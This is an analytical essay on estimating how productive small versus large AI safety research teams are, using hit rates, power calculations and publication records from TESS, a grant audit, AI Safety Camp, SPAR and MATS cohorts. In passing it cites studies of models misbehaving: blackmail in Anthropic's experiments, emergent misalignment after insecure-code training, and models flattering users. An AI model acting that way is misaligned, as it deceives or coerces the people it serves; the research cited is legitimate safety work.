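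The available estimates of how much AI speeds up research are too far apart to give a single factor by which to multiply recent researcher-years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That figure describes a whole company's progress on tasks that are easy to check, and safety research may have gained more or less.

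Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because the staff answered quickly and informally, and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

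Academic scientists report smaller gains. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists, who followed up on the output after about a third of their requests. UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas* reports that respondents to an accompanying survey of 251 scientists said they completed research tasks nearly twice as fast, though about 45% had to spend time checking or correcting answers. The gain for a whole project is smaller if only some of its tasks speed up. If those tasks used to take half of a researcher's time, doubling their speed means the project takes 75% as long, a one-third gain in speed.

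Estimates range from 1.3 to 12, so a correction factor could introduce more error than it removes. Comparing small and large teams within the same calendar year is safer. If AI multiplies both groups' output by the same amount, the ratio of their rates doesn't change. If it multiplies small teams' output by 1.3 and large teams' by 2, otherwise equal groups will have a small-to-large ratio of 0.65. This could easily happen, because company researchers can use models that nobody outside has. Records should therefore list each project's agent-hours and computing costs next to its researcher-years, so readers can see whether the groups had similar help.

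AI may also change which papers pass the citation threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the range of subjects that science covers. If teams that use more AI also attract more citations, anyone who counts hits with a citation threshold will attribute the difference to team size.

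### Estimating a rate from a few hits

The standard model for rare events treats hits as a Poisson count, which assumes that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is *λ* and the group works *Y* researcher-years, the chance of exactly *k* hits is

P(*k*) = e^(−*λY*) (*λY*)^*k* / *k*!

The exact 95% interval contains the rates that are compatible with the count, *k*. Its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time. For the two equally productive groups in the earlier example, this method gives the following intervals.

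| | Small teams | Large teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 | 2 |
| Researcher-years | 300 | 100 |
| Estimated hit rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.007 to 0.044 | 0.002 to 0.072 |

The two estimates are identical, but the data are weak evidence that the groups are equally productive. Small teams worked three-quarters of the researcher-years, so if size makes no difference, each hit has a 75% chance of coming from a small team. They had six of the eight hits, and the exact interval for that share runs from 35% to 97%. This corresponds to a ratio of small-team to large-team hit rates between about 0.18 and 10, so small teams could be less than a fifth as productive as large ones or ten times as productive.

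A group with no hits has an estimated rate of zero, but its true rate may be well above that. If the true rate is *λ*, the chance of no hits in *Y* researcher-years is e^(−*λY*), which falls to 5% when *λY* is about 3. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*Y*. Ten pairs who work for two years without a hit have spent 40 researcher-years, so their rate could still be as high as 0.075, nearly four times the rate in the table. The limit falls to 0.02 after 150 researcher-years without a hit.

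Another approach starts from what is already known about similar teams. The analyst describes the plausible rates with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like *a* hits already seen in *b* researcher-years. After *k* new hits in *Y* years, the average of the updated distribution is

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *Y*)

The pair from the earlier table had one hit in four researcher-years, an apparent rate of 0.25. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 100, that hit raises the estimate only slightly, from 0.03 to 4/104, or 0.038. A pair with no hits in the same four researcher-years would get 3/104, or 0.029, so the two pairs that seemed to be at opposite ends of the ranking are now close together.

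This result depends on how much teams differ. The starting distribution puts 95% of teams between 0.006 and 0.072 hits per researcher-year. Someone who believes that most teams achieve almost nothing and a few are extraordinary could choose *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 10, which gives the same average but a much wider spread. The successful pair's estimate then becomes 1.3/14, or 0.093. Much of the disagreement about brilliant small teams is about how wide this spread should be, and the way to settle it is with repeated records of the same teams. The analyst should use the same distribution for small and large teams, because otherwise the choice of distribution will partly determine how they compare.

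### How many hits the comparison needs

If one size of team really is twice as productive as the other, a study needs enough hits to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

Let *k_s* and *k_l* be the expected hits for small and large teams. The natural logarithm of the observed rate ratio has a variance of about 1/*k_s* + 1/*k_l*. For the chosen power and risk of error, a true ratio of 2 must satisfy

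ln 2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*k_s* + 1/*k_l*)

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Solving for the variance gives about 0.061. If both groups work the same number of researcher-years, the better group has twice as many hits, so the variance is 1.5 divided by the other group's hits. The other group therefore needs about 24.5 hits and the better group 49, about 73 in all.

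At rates of 0.02 and 0.04 hits per researcher-year, each group would have to work about 1,225 researcher-years, or 2,450 together. A field of 600 people would take about four years to do that, assuming every project came from either a small or a large team and left a complete record. With small teams doing three-quarters of the work, the total rises to about 2,700 researcher-years if large teams have the higher rate, or about 3,800 if small teams do. A stricter threshold that made hits ten times rarer would multiply these totals by ten.

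Bigger differences can be detected much sooner. Finding a fourfold difference, with rates of 0.02 and 0.08, would take about 25 hits and 510 researcher-years. Good records from the whole field could therefore be used within a year or so to test whether small teams are several times as productive as large ones, but there may never be enough data to test whether they are 50% more productive this way.

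All of these numbers depend on hits being independent, and they probably aren't. The famous small-team results share researchers, and several groups of fellows can work from one mentor's good idea. If hits always came in threes, 73 of them would provide only as much information as 24 independent ones. The study would then need about 220 hits and 7,350 researcher-years, or twelve years of the field's work.

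Longer records don't fully solve this. If the standard deviation of mentors' true hit rates equals their average, the study would need at least 33 mentors on each side even if the analyst knew every rate perfectly, because a few exceptional mentors could all happen to work with teams of the same size. To get an interval that accounts for differences between mentors, the analyst can draw mentors at random from the list, with repeats allowed, include all of their projects, and recalculate the rate ratio. The spread of the ratio over a few thousand such draws gives the interval. It is still unreliable with only five or six mentors.

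Recent projects lower the measured rate because their researcher-years are already in the denominator but most of their citations haven't arrived. Suppose a group spent 100 researcher-years on projects that began three years ago, 100 on projects from two years ago and 100 on projects from last year. Suppose also that older records suggest 100%, 60% and 10% of eventual hits pass the threshold by those ages. The group then has 100 + 60 + 10 = 170 effective researcher-years. Three hits so far imply a rate of 0.018 per researcher-year, whereas dividing by the full 300 would give 0.01. If small teams' projects are newer on average, the uncorrected rate makes those teams look worse than they are. The percentages may also differ between groups, for example because a company reviews papers before releasing them.

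A simpler method is to include only projects that began at least three years ago and judge every paper on its citations in the first two years after release. The analyst must exclude all newer projects, because dropping the obscure ones while keeping one that is already famous would reintroduce survivorship bias.

### From a hit rate to a funding decision

Hit rates are averages. Even if they are measured exactly, the marginal effect, which is the change in total hits from adding one more person, can be larger in teams with a lower average. Suppose 300 people in small teams produce nine hits a year, or 0.03 each, and 100 people in large teams produce two, or 0.02 each. If small teams are running short of mentors and good questions, so that their total grows only with the square root of their numbers, one more person adds half the average, or 0.015 hits a year. If the large teams' total still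 grows in proportion to their staff, one more person there adds 0.02, so the next hire should go to a large team even though small teams have the higher average.

Even exact rates would not show that team size caused the difference. Suppose that questions that are cheap to study yield 0.04 hits per researcher-year and expensive ones yield 0.01, whatever the size of the team. Small teams spend 80% of their time on cheap questions, and large teams spend 20%. Small teams' overall rate is then 0.034, more than twice large teams' rate of 0.016, but splitting up a large team would not change its members' rate unless they also changed their questions. Comparing teams that work on similar questions would reveal this, but it would not correct for unrecorded differences, such as the best researchers' preference for working in pairs.

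A lottery would deal with both problems. A funder with more good applications than money could choose at random which teams of four receive a fifth member for two years, then compare their hits with those of the teams that stayed at four. But this would require far more teams than the field has. At 0.03 hits per researcher-year, a team of four can expect 0.24 hits in two years, and a team of five 0.30 if the new member is as productive as the rest. By the same formula as before, detecting that difference would take about 640 hits from some 2,400 teams. Having experts score every project blind could reduce the number considerably, because even the many teams that never have a hit would then provide some information.

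## How to find the projects that produced nothing

A search of the literature won't find most failed projects. The reliable method is to start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as a funder's grants or a programme's projects, and find out what happened to every entry. Entries that left no trace stay in the count as unknowns. Dropping them would bring back survivorship bias, because they are more likely than the others to have failed.

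A list that records projects at an earlier stage includes more of the failures. A list of conference talks omits projects that collapsed before there was anything to present, and even a list of grants omits people who gave up when their applications failed.

### Survey experiments in the social sciences

The model case comes from political science. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers submit proposals, other scholars review them, and TESS runs the best ones, having accepted about 23% since 2010. Every study in the archive had therefore passed a quality check before anyone knew its result. TESS also required enough respondents to detect an effect, so a study that found nothing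 was not simply too small.

The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched online for a paper from each one, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They excluded seven studies that had appeared as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they couldn't determine. They called a study's results strong if the tests supported all or most of its hypotheses, null if all or most went unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

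| Result | Never written up | Written but unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) | 82 |
| Strong | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) | 91 |
| All | 45 (20%) | 70 (32%) | 106 (48%) | 221 |

Of the published studies, 53% had strong results and 9% had null results. Of all the studies, including the unpublished ones, 41% had strong results and 22% had null results.

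Most of the missing null results never reached an editor. Written papers had a 59% chance of publication if the result was null and 64% if it was strong, which is not a significant difference. Twenty-six authors explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had moved on to other work. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

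Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, repeated the exercise for late 2012 to early 2018, but started from applications instead of accepted studies. They asked about 794 proposals and received answers about 544. TESS had rejected 437 of those, and the applicants had dropped 113 of the rejected projects altogether, all of which a list of accepted studies would have missed.

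Among the accepted studies, 28% of those without a significant result never became a paper, compared with 65% in the earlier period. The later journal article, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, concludes that researchers had become substantially less likely to leave such results unwritten. Part of the drop may come from a change in categories, because Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance and had no category for mixed results. If all the mixed results in the earlier period had counted as non-significant, the earlier figure would have been 32%.

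These percentages don't carry over to AI safety, because a null result is different from a project without influence. A project can produce a strong result that goes unread, or a null result that changes what a whole field works on. But the reasons the authors gave probably apply. A safety researcher can post a negative result on a forum without an editor's approval, so whether outsiders hear of it depends even more on whether the researcher bothers to write it up.

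### An audit of grants

The closest equivalent in AI safety is a 2021 audit by Nuño Sempere, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He looked up the grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He judged 23 of the grants and left out the other five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

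| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

If the first two rows count as successes and the six unknowns as failures, 11 of the 23 grants succeeded, or 48%. Dropping the unknowns raises the rate to 65% (11 of 17), and counting them all as successes raises it to 74%. The unknown grants were larger than average, so the choice matters more when measuring success by funding. Successful grants received 41% of the money counting the unknowns as failures, and 63% leaving them out.

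Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% but gave no calculation for that range. The 41% by funding is close to its upper end, as is the 39% that results from also counting the five excluded grants as failures. If only better-than-expected grants count as successes, the rate is 26% of all 23 grants or 35% of the 17 with a verdict. Sempere found his figure intuitively disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for a strategy that relies on a few big successes.

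Some projects that appear to have produced nothing did produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, because he wanted most of the value of a full evaluation for a fraction of the effort. At first he was inclined to assume that grantees with little online presence had produced nothing. When he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. This is why Franco and colleagues wrote to so many authors. Emailing the six grantees whose outcomes were unknown might have narrowed the range of 48% to 74% considerably.

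Even a complete version of this audit would not give a hit rate for safety research. Sempere judged grants against expectations, so a modest project that met them counts as a success even if it influenced no one. Many of the grants were also not for research. His two published examples are $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, and $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement, that round's 21 grants also paid for a biosecurity summit, a careers workshop and the expansion of a forecasting website. At least four of the grants, at $30,000 each, went to individuals for technical research related to AI safety.

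Sempere kept the other verdicts private, although he shared them with some of the fund's managers. He expected that a public list would distress people whose projects had failed, most of whom he thought had taken reasonable risks, and that a mistaken verdict could do a grantee disproportionate harm. As a result, nobody else can pick out the research grants and calculate their success rate. A future auditor could avoid this problem by publishing a table without names that gives each project's type, team size, researcher-months and outcome, in categories broad enough that readers can't identify the grantees.

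He also noticed that grantees with experience of the work they proposed seemed to do much better. He suggested that people often pursue an idea unpaid, show that they can do it, and only then get a grant. If so, a list of grants omits many unsuccessful people who stopped before getting one, as well as the unpaid work of those who succeeded. Both omissions make small teams look more productive than they are.

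### Project lists as starting points

Programmes for new researchers often publish their projects before the work begins. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which brought the CoinRun team together, reported that its first eight editions included 74 teams and 251 participants. The CoinRun paper is therefore one famous result from 74 teams. If each participant worked ten hours a week for three months, the minimum that AI Safety Camp asked of team members in 2025, the eight editions took about 16 researcher-years, and one hit gives a rate of 0.06 per researcher-year. The true rate could be lower, because some teams kept working after the camp ended, or higher, because other camp papers might pass the threshold. Choosing a camp that is known to have produced a famous paper also inflates the rate.

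Before its 2025 camp, AI Safety Camp published summaries of the planned projects, and afterwards it published a description of what the teams had done. Some teams had done something very different from their plan. One planned to study how descriptions of flawed rewards in training data affect a model's tendency to exploit them. It instead measured whether models update their beliefs in line with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. Another planned to test the safety of models across languages and instead wrote an overview of methods for editing a model's internal representations. An analyst who searched for the original titles might have recorded both projects as failures, so it is safer to track the team members.

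Two of the planned projects still needed a leader when the list came out. A project that never starts uses no researcher-years, so it should have its own category instead of counting as a failure. Headcount can also overstate a team's size. The team that studied how models learn differential equations lists 23 members, so it counts as large because it exceeds the cut-off of fifteen. But its members worked ten hours a week, so together they did about as much work as six full-time people.

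The descriptions include disappointments that would rarely get a paper of their own. One team studying the information that sparse autoencoders miss got stuck training a tool it needed for one experiment and got inconclusive results from another.

The most thorough follow-up of the camp tracked people instead of projects. The organisers commissioned it from Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors are alumni of the camp. The researchers looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had no AI publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting work from their camp projects. On closer inspection, eight of the 21 had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

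Holton and Yagudin also sent a survey to past participants. Four of the 24 who replied, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it made no such difference to anyone who didn't reply, the figure is four out of 249, or 1.6%. The range is wide because nine in ten participants did not reply. They did not assess the quality of the research, so their figures don't measure how many of the camp's projects were hits.

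A larger set of projects comes from SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs new researchers with mentors for three months of part-time work. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 80 in its autumn round, and its website lists 137 for spring 2026. Many are about policy, so an analyst would need to separate out the technical ones. The organisers tell applicants in *Research program for AI risks* that most projects lead to published papers or preprints, but they give no figure.

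Checking that statement would be a useful first test of the method. The analyst would save the lists for both 2025 rounds, ask each mentor what came of the project and how many hours people worked, and report the unknowns separately. Most of these projects are too recent for the analyst to judge their influence, but the analyst could already find out how many produced a paper. The study could also include the 2026 SPAR projects and the AI Safety Camp projects that ran from January to April 2026. Hours would be easier to collect for these newer projects, while the people involved still remember them.

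### What happens to failures inside companies

Large AI companies don't publish lists of the research projects they start, so outsiders learn about unsuccessful ones mainly from former employees and the press. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

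An embargo only delays a paper, which does little harm if the analyst counts citations from the date of release, but a blocked paper is never counted. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A policy like this could block a lot of safety research, because safety researchers often look for weaknesses in models. Anthropic, however, published the blackmail experiments even though its own models were among those that misbehaved.

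The former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not rigour. This is one anonymous person's account, but it helps to separate two effects of review. If a company blocks a finished paper, the hit rate's denominator should include the researcher-years spent on it. If researchers avoid a topic because they expect a refusal, they lose no time and the hit rate for the work they do instead is still accurate, but the company's research covers fewer of the questions that embarrass it.

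Review also affects only work that someone has written up. In the TESS archive, 31 of the 38 unpublished null results had no manuscript. If company researchers behave similarly, even a complete log of review decisions would miss most of their failed projects. Records of staff assignments and computing budgets would catch more of them, since a project uses staff and computing long before anyone drafts a paper. A company could publish yearly totals of the projects it started, published, withheld and dropped, with the researcher-years spent on each group, without describing any of the research.

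Companies do publish some failures. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, the method in the five-author paper by Cunningham and colleagues. When the team tested whether the method helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, simpler detectors trained directly on the model's internal activity did better, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Transformer later reported that DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on understanding models' internal mechanisms.

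A published negative result on sparse autoencoders is useful to other researchers, but it is little evidence of how many company projects fail. Sparse autoencoders were popular, so evidence against them had a ready audience, and the report could even count as a success if enough people cite it. A failed test of an idea that nobody else had tried would have had few readers, so the team would have had less reason to write it up. Published negative results are therefore selected too, and adding them to a list of successes does not produce a complete list of projects.

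Company restrictions can also hide the work of small outside teams. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. If a company stops an outside team of four from publishing a finding,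 the team's researcher-years still belong in the small-team total.

The public lists cover mostly small projects, and using them to correct only the small-team figures can make the comparison worse. Suppose small and large teams are equally productive and half of each group's researcher-years are missing from the record, so the errors cancel out in the ratio. If an analyst then recovers all the missing small-team years but none of the large-team ones, small teams will appear half as productive as large ones. Until companies release their totals, the analyst can report a range based on how many large-team years might be missing. If between none and 60% are missing, and all of the large teams' hits are visible, the true ratio of small-team to large-team hit rates is between 1 and 2.5 times the calculated one.

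## What fellowship records show

A research fellowship's admissions list is another good starting point, because fellows stay on it even if their projects fail. The organisers also set the dates in advance, so an outsider can estimate each group's researcher-years. Most fellows work alone or with a few others. Fellowships therefore provide the best denominator now available for small-team work in AI safety, although the published figures are patchy.

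### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and research managers help them plan and carry out their projects. Fellows can then apply for an extension. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the current terms as six months of funding with the option to apply for six more. Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's evaluation and a review of the proposed research, and about 80% of recent applicants were accepted.

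MATS's first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. Three years later, according to the program's *Summer 2025*, there were 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to be mentors.

The MATS programme's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, lists its totals since late 2021: 631 participants, more than 220 papers, more than 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each). When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, its totals were 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. The number of papers grew by about half between the two counts, while citations rose to more than two and a half times the earlier total. Older papers keep collecting citations after their authors have left, so the citation total can rise steeply even if the fellows' productivity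 doesn't change.

The totals of 220 papers and 631 participants don't show how many fellows published nothing. They work out to about one paper for every three participants, but several fellows may share a paper, and the newest participants have had little time to write one.

### Publications by cohort

A better source is MATS (2026), an unsigned working analysis of the programme's own records, dated 10 May. It is meant mainly to improve how fellows are selected. One part, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, uses a tracker of alumni publications to show how many fellows in each group have published at least once. Another part, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, reports the same groups' answers to the 2025 alumni survey.

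The analysis labels the groups 5.0, 5.1, 6.0 and so on. MATS used "MATS 5.1" for the extension that followed the fifth main programme, so a label ending in .1 means the extension. Each fellow appears once, under the latest phase they attended. The fellows in 6.0, for example, did the main programme in summer 2024 but not the extension.

| Latest phase attended | Fellows in tracker | With a publication | Median papers | Mean citations | Survey: share reporting a publication |
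|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 5, main | 26 | 14 (54%) | 1 | 41.7 | 100% of 6 |
| Cohort 5, extension | 25 | 19 (76%) | 1 | 45.9 | 100% of 4 |
| Cohort 6, main | 42 | 26 (62%) | 1 | 33.0 | 64% of 11 |
| Cohort 6, extension | 33 | 31 (94%) | 3 | 37.8 | 83% of 12 |
| Cohort 7, main | 27 | 19 (70%) | 2 | 10.3 | 70% of 10 |
| Cohort 7, extension | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 | 18.9 | 75% of 20 |
| Cohort 8, main | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0.9 | 40% of 15 |
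| Cohort 8, extension | 75 | 47 (63%) | 1 | 8.3 | 33% of 18 |
| Cohort 9, main | 87 | 12 (14%) | 0 | 2.2 | no data |

Across both phases, 57 of 75 fellows in cohort 6 and 56 of 73 in cohort 7 had a publication, so about a quarter of each cohort had none. The share with a publication is lower for cohort 8 (59%) and far lower for cohort 9, but those fellows had much less time. According to the analysis, cohort 9 had an estimated six months to publish, and cohort 6 about two years.

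A fellow without a tracked publication may still have produced something useful, such as a software tool or a blog post. Other fellows may have written their tracked publications after leaving, about different projects.

The cohort 6 figures show how much selection can matter. Of the fellows who went on to the extension, 94% published, compared with 62% of those who didn't. Mentors had already seen ten weeks of each fellow's work when they helped choose who continued. Someone who looked only at the extension would think that fellows failed to publish less often than they did.

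Extension fellows also had more time. MATS's *Program Overview* gives dates that match summer 2024, with a main phase from 17 June to 23 August and an extension from 9 September to 20 December. Fellows who stopped after the main phase had 10 weeks, and those who continued had about 25. The main-phase-only group worked about 8 researcher-years and had 26 published fellows, or 3.2 per researcher-year. The extension group worked about 16 researcher-years and had 31 published fellows, or 2.0 per researcher-year. The extension group did worse by this measure, partly because it counts each published fellow only once. The median extension fellow had three papers, compared with one in the other group.

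The table also leaves out 12 of the 63 fellows in cohort 5, whose two rows add up to only 51. Nearly all of the missing fellows seem to come from the extension, which took 36 fellows but has only 25 in the table. Most likely, they returned for a later cohort and appear in that cohort's row instead. Cohort 5's publication rate is 71% if all 12 published and 52% if none did. The true rate is probably closer to 71%, because fellows whom MATS admitted twice are unlikely to be its least productive.

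### What alumni report about themselves

The 2025 survey's bias towards successful alumni seems clearest in cohort 5. All ten respondents reported a publication. Six of them were from the main-phase group, for which the tracker lists a publication for only 14 of 26 fellows. If the ten had been a random sample of the 51 fellows in the tracker, the chance that all of them had published would be less than 1%. The survey may have used a looser definition of a publication, but part of the gap is probably because published fellows were more willing to reply.

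For later cohorts, the publication rate is no higher in the survey than in the tracker. In cohort 6, 17 of 23 respondents (74%) reported a publication, compared with 76% in the tracker. In cohort 8, the figures are 36% and 59%. The survey took place in the third quarter of 2025, months before the analysis of the tracker, so some papers had yet to appear. The analysis also counted missing answers as "no". Both would lower the survey figures and could hide a bias towards successful alumni.

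The survey table may contain errors too. It puts all 18 respondents from the cohort 8 extension at leading AI companies, although that cohort's main programme only ended in August 2025.

An earlier survey covered the first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS got replies from 72 alumni, or 46%, and 68% of those who replied had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, so this figure isn't comparable with a count of papers. The rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if nobody who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

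Of the 72 respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak answer, and few people can know what they would otherwise have done.

MATS's retrospective on the spring 2024 extension is more informative about projects that disappointed. It draws on a survey at the end of the extension, which 16 of the 36 fellows answered, and a follow-up about five months later, which 18 answered. About 75% had published their results in some form, including a forum post or a code repository. The retrospective also gives a figure of 57% for formal papers but defines it in two ways. In the summary, it is the share of published work that a conference accepted. In the main text, it is the share of all fellows who published a peer-reviewed paper. For 36 fellows, the first definition would mean about 15 people and the second about 21.

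The fellows were evenly divided on whether their output had fallen below, met or exceeded their original goals. So about a third of those who answered were disappointed with their results, even though mentors had endorsed them and nobody had dropped out. A list of papers would not show this, since a project can fall short of its goals and still lead to a publication.

### From publications to hits

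A fellow with one paper counts as published, however few people read it. The rate is much lower under a stricter threshold. In the 2025 survey, 74% of cohort 6 respondents had any publication, but only 43% had a paper at a top conference. For cohort 7, the figures were 73% and 30%.

The average citation counts in the cohort table can't identify hits either, because a few papers receive most of the citations. MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists 19 papers from cohort 5 with a citation count for each, and a similar MATS page lists 35 papers from cohort 6.

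| | Cohort 5 | Cohort 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers listed | 19 | 35 |
| Total citations | 1,238 | 1,215 |
| Mean per paper | 65 | 35 |
| Median per paper | 20 | 15 |
| Most-cited paper | 449 | 389 |
| Share of citations held by the top four papers | 68% | 50% |

The most-cited paper from cohort 5 showed that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to score it higher than writing by others. The nine least-cited papers from that cohort together account for 4% of its citations. The most-cited paper from cohort 6 found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request. The two columns don't compare the cohorts fairly, because most of the cohort 5 counts appear to date from mid-2026 and those for cohort 6 from December 2025.

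One highly cited paper can greatly raise a group's average. If one of the 26 fellows in the first row of the cohort table had written the paper with 449 citations, it would account for 17 of the group's average of 41.7, even if the other 25 had no part in it.

Shared papers raise the averages further. Multiplying the tracker's mean citations by the number of fellows gives about 2,230 citations for cohort 5, but the 19 listed papers have 1,238. The tracker probably uses full counting, which credits all of a paper's citations to each fellow who worked on it. One paper on making models more robust to harmful requests has 128 citations and five credited fellows, so it would add 640 to the total. Counting all 19 papers this way gives 2,419, close to the tracker's figure.

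Some of the papers are not small-team work. In cohort 5, 18 of the 19 papers have at most eight authors and the other has 11. In cohort 6, 28 of the 35 have at most eight, four have between nine and 12, and three have 15 or more. MATS's *Summer 2023* cohort has the clearest examples. Its fellows are credited on the five-author sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which has 1,062 citations, but also on a paper with 21 authors and 924 citations and another with 57 authors and 390 citations. Treating all of that cohort's citations as small-team output would count two large projects among its biggest successes.

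MATS also names the fellows on each paper in its publications list, so the credit can be divided. A well-known paper on "emergent misalignment" has eight authors, one of whom was a fellow. It found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A paper on models' tendency to flatter their users has 19 authors, also including one fellow. Under fractional counting, the fellows' share is one-eighth of the first paper and one-nineteenth of the second.

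### One cohort in researcher-years

Cohort 5 is the best one to convert into researcher-years because MATS has published the size and length of both phases. The main programme had 63 fellows for 10 weeks, or 630 weeks of work. The extension had 36 fellows and ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, which adds about 597 weeks. The total is 1,227 weeks, or 23.6 researcher-years, assuming everyone worked full time for the whole of each phase. Extension fellows did work full time, according to the retrospective, but some may have started late.

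Mentors add little to this. At the current minimum of one hour a week per fellow, they would have spent 630 hours during the main phase, or 0.3 researcher-years.

A paper counts as a hit here if the cohort's page lists at least 100 citations for it. This threshold is arbitrary, but defining hits as the most-cited tenth of safety papers would require data on every safety paper from that year. Four of the 19 papers qualify, which gives 0.17 hits per researcher-year (exact 95% interval 0.05 to 0.43).

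Even that interval is too narrow, because the hits are not independent. Three fellows and their mentor Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, worked on two of the four papers. One of the fellows, Aengus Lynch, later led the blackmail study.

Fellows also wrote only part of each paper. One of the three authors on the first was a fellow, as were three of five on the second, two of three on the third and five of 11 on the fourth. These shares add up to about two papers, so the rate under fractional counting is 0.09. This rate is more consistent with the denominator, which includes only the fellows' time.

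The larger problem is the time spent after the programme. The cohort 6 page includes the blackmail study, which came out in June 2025, six months after that cohort's extension ended, so researchers must have done some of that work outside the programme dates. If the 63 fellows of cohort 5 spent an average of six more months on their projects, the total would rise to 55 researcher-years, and the rate would be 0.07 with full credit for each paper and 0.04 with fractional credit. The rate for one cohort at a fixed threshold can therefore range from 0.04 to 0.17, depending on how the analyst treats co-authors and later work.

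A more reliable estimate would need a list of all the cohort's projects, including those that stopped, with the weeks each person spent on each project and each paper's citations a fixed time after publication.

MATS may already hold much of the project list. Fellows submit a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* matched these scores to publication records for 263 fellows in cohorts 7 to 9.

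Reviewers' scores cannot replace following the projects to the end. Their correlation with whether a fellow published was 0.08 in cohort 7, −0.03 in cohort 8 and 0.04 in cohort 9, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The newer cohorts had little time to publish, which could hide a relationship, but the result for cohort 7 is also close to zero. Reviewers evidently had little idea which plans would lead to a paper, and predicting which will be influential is presumably harder.

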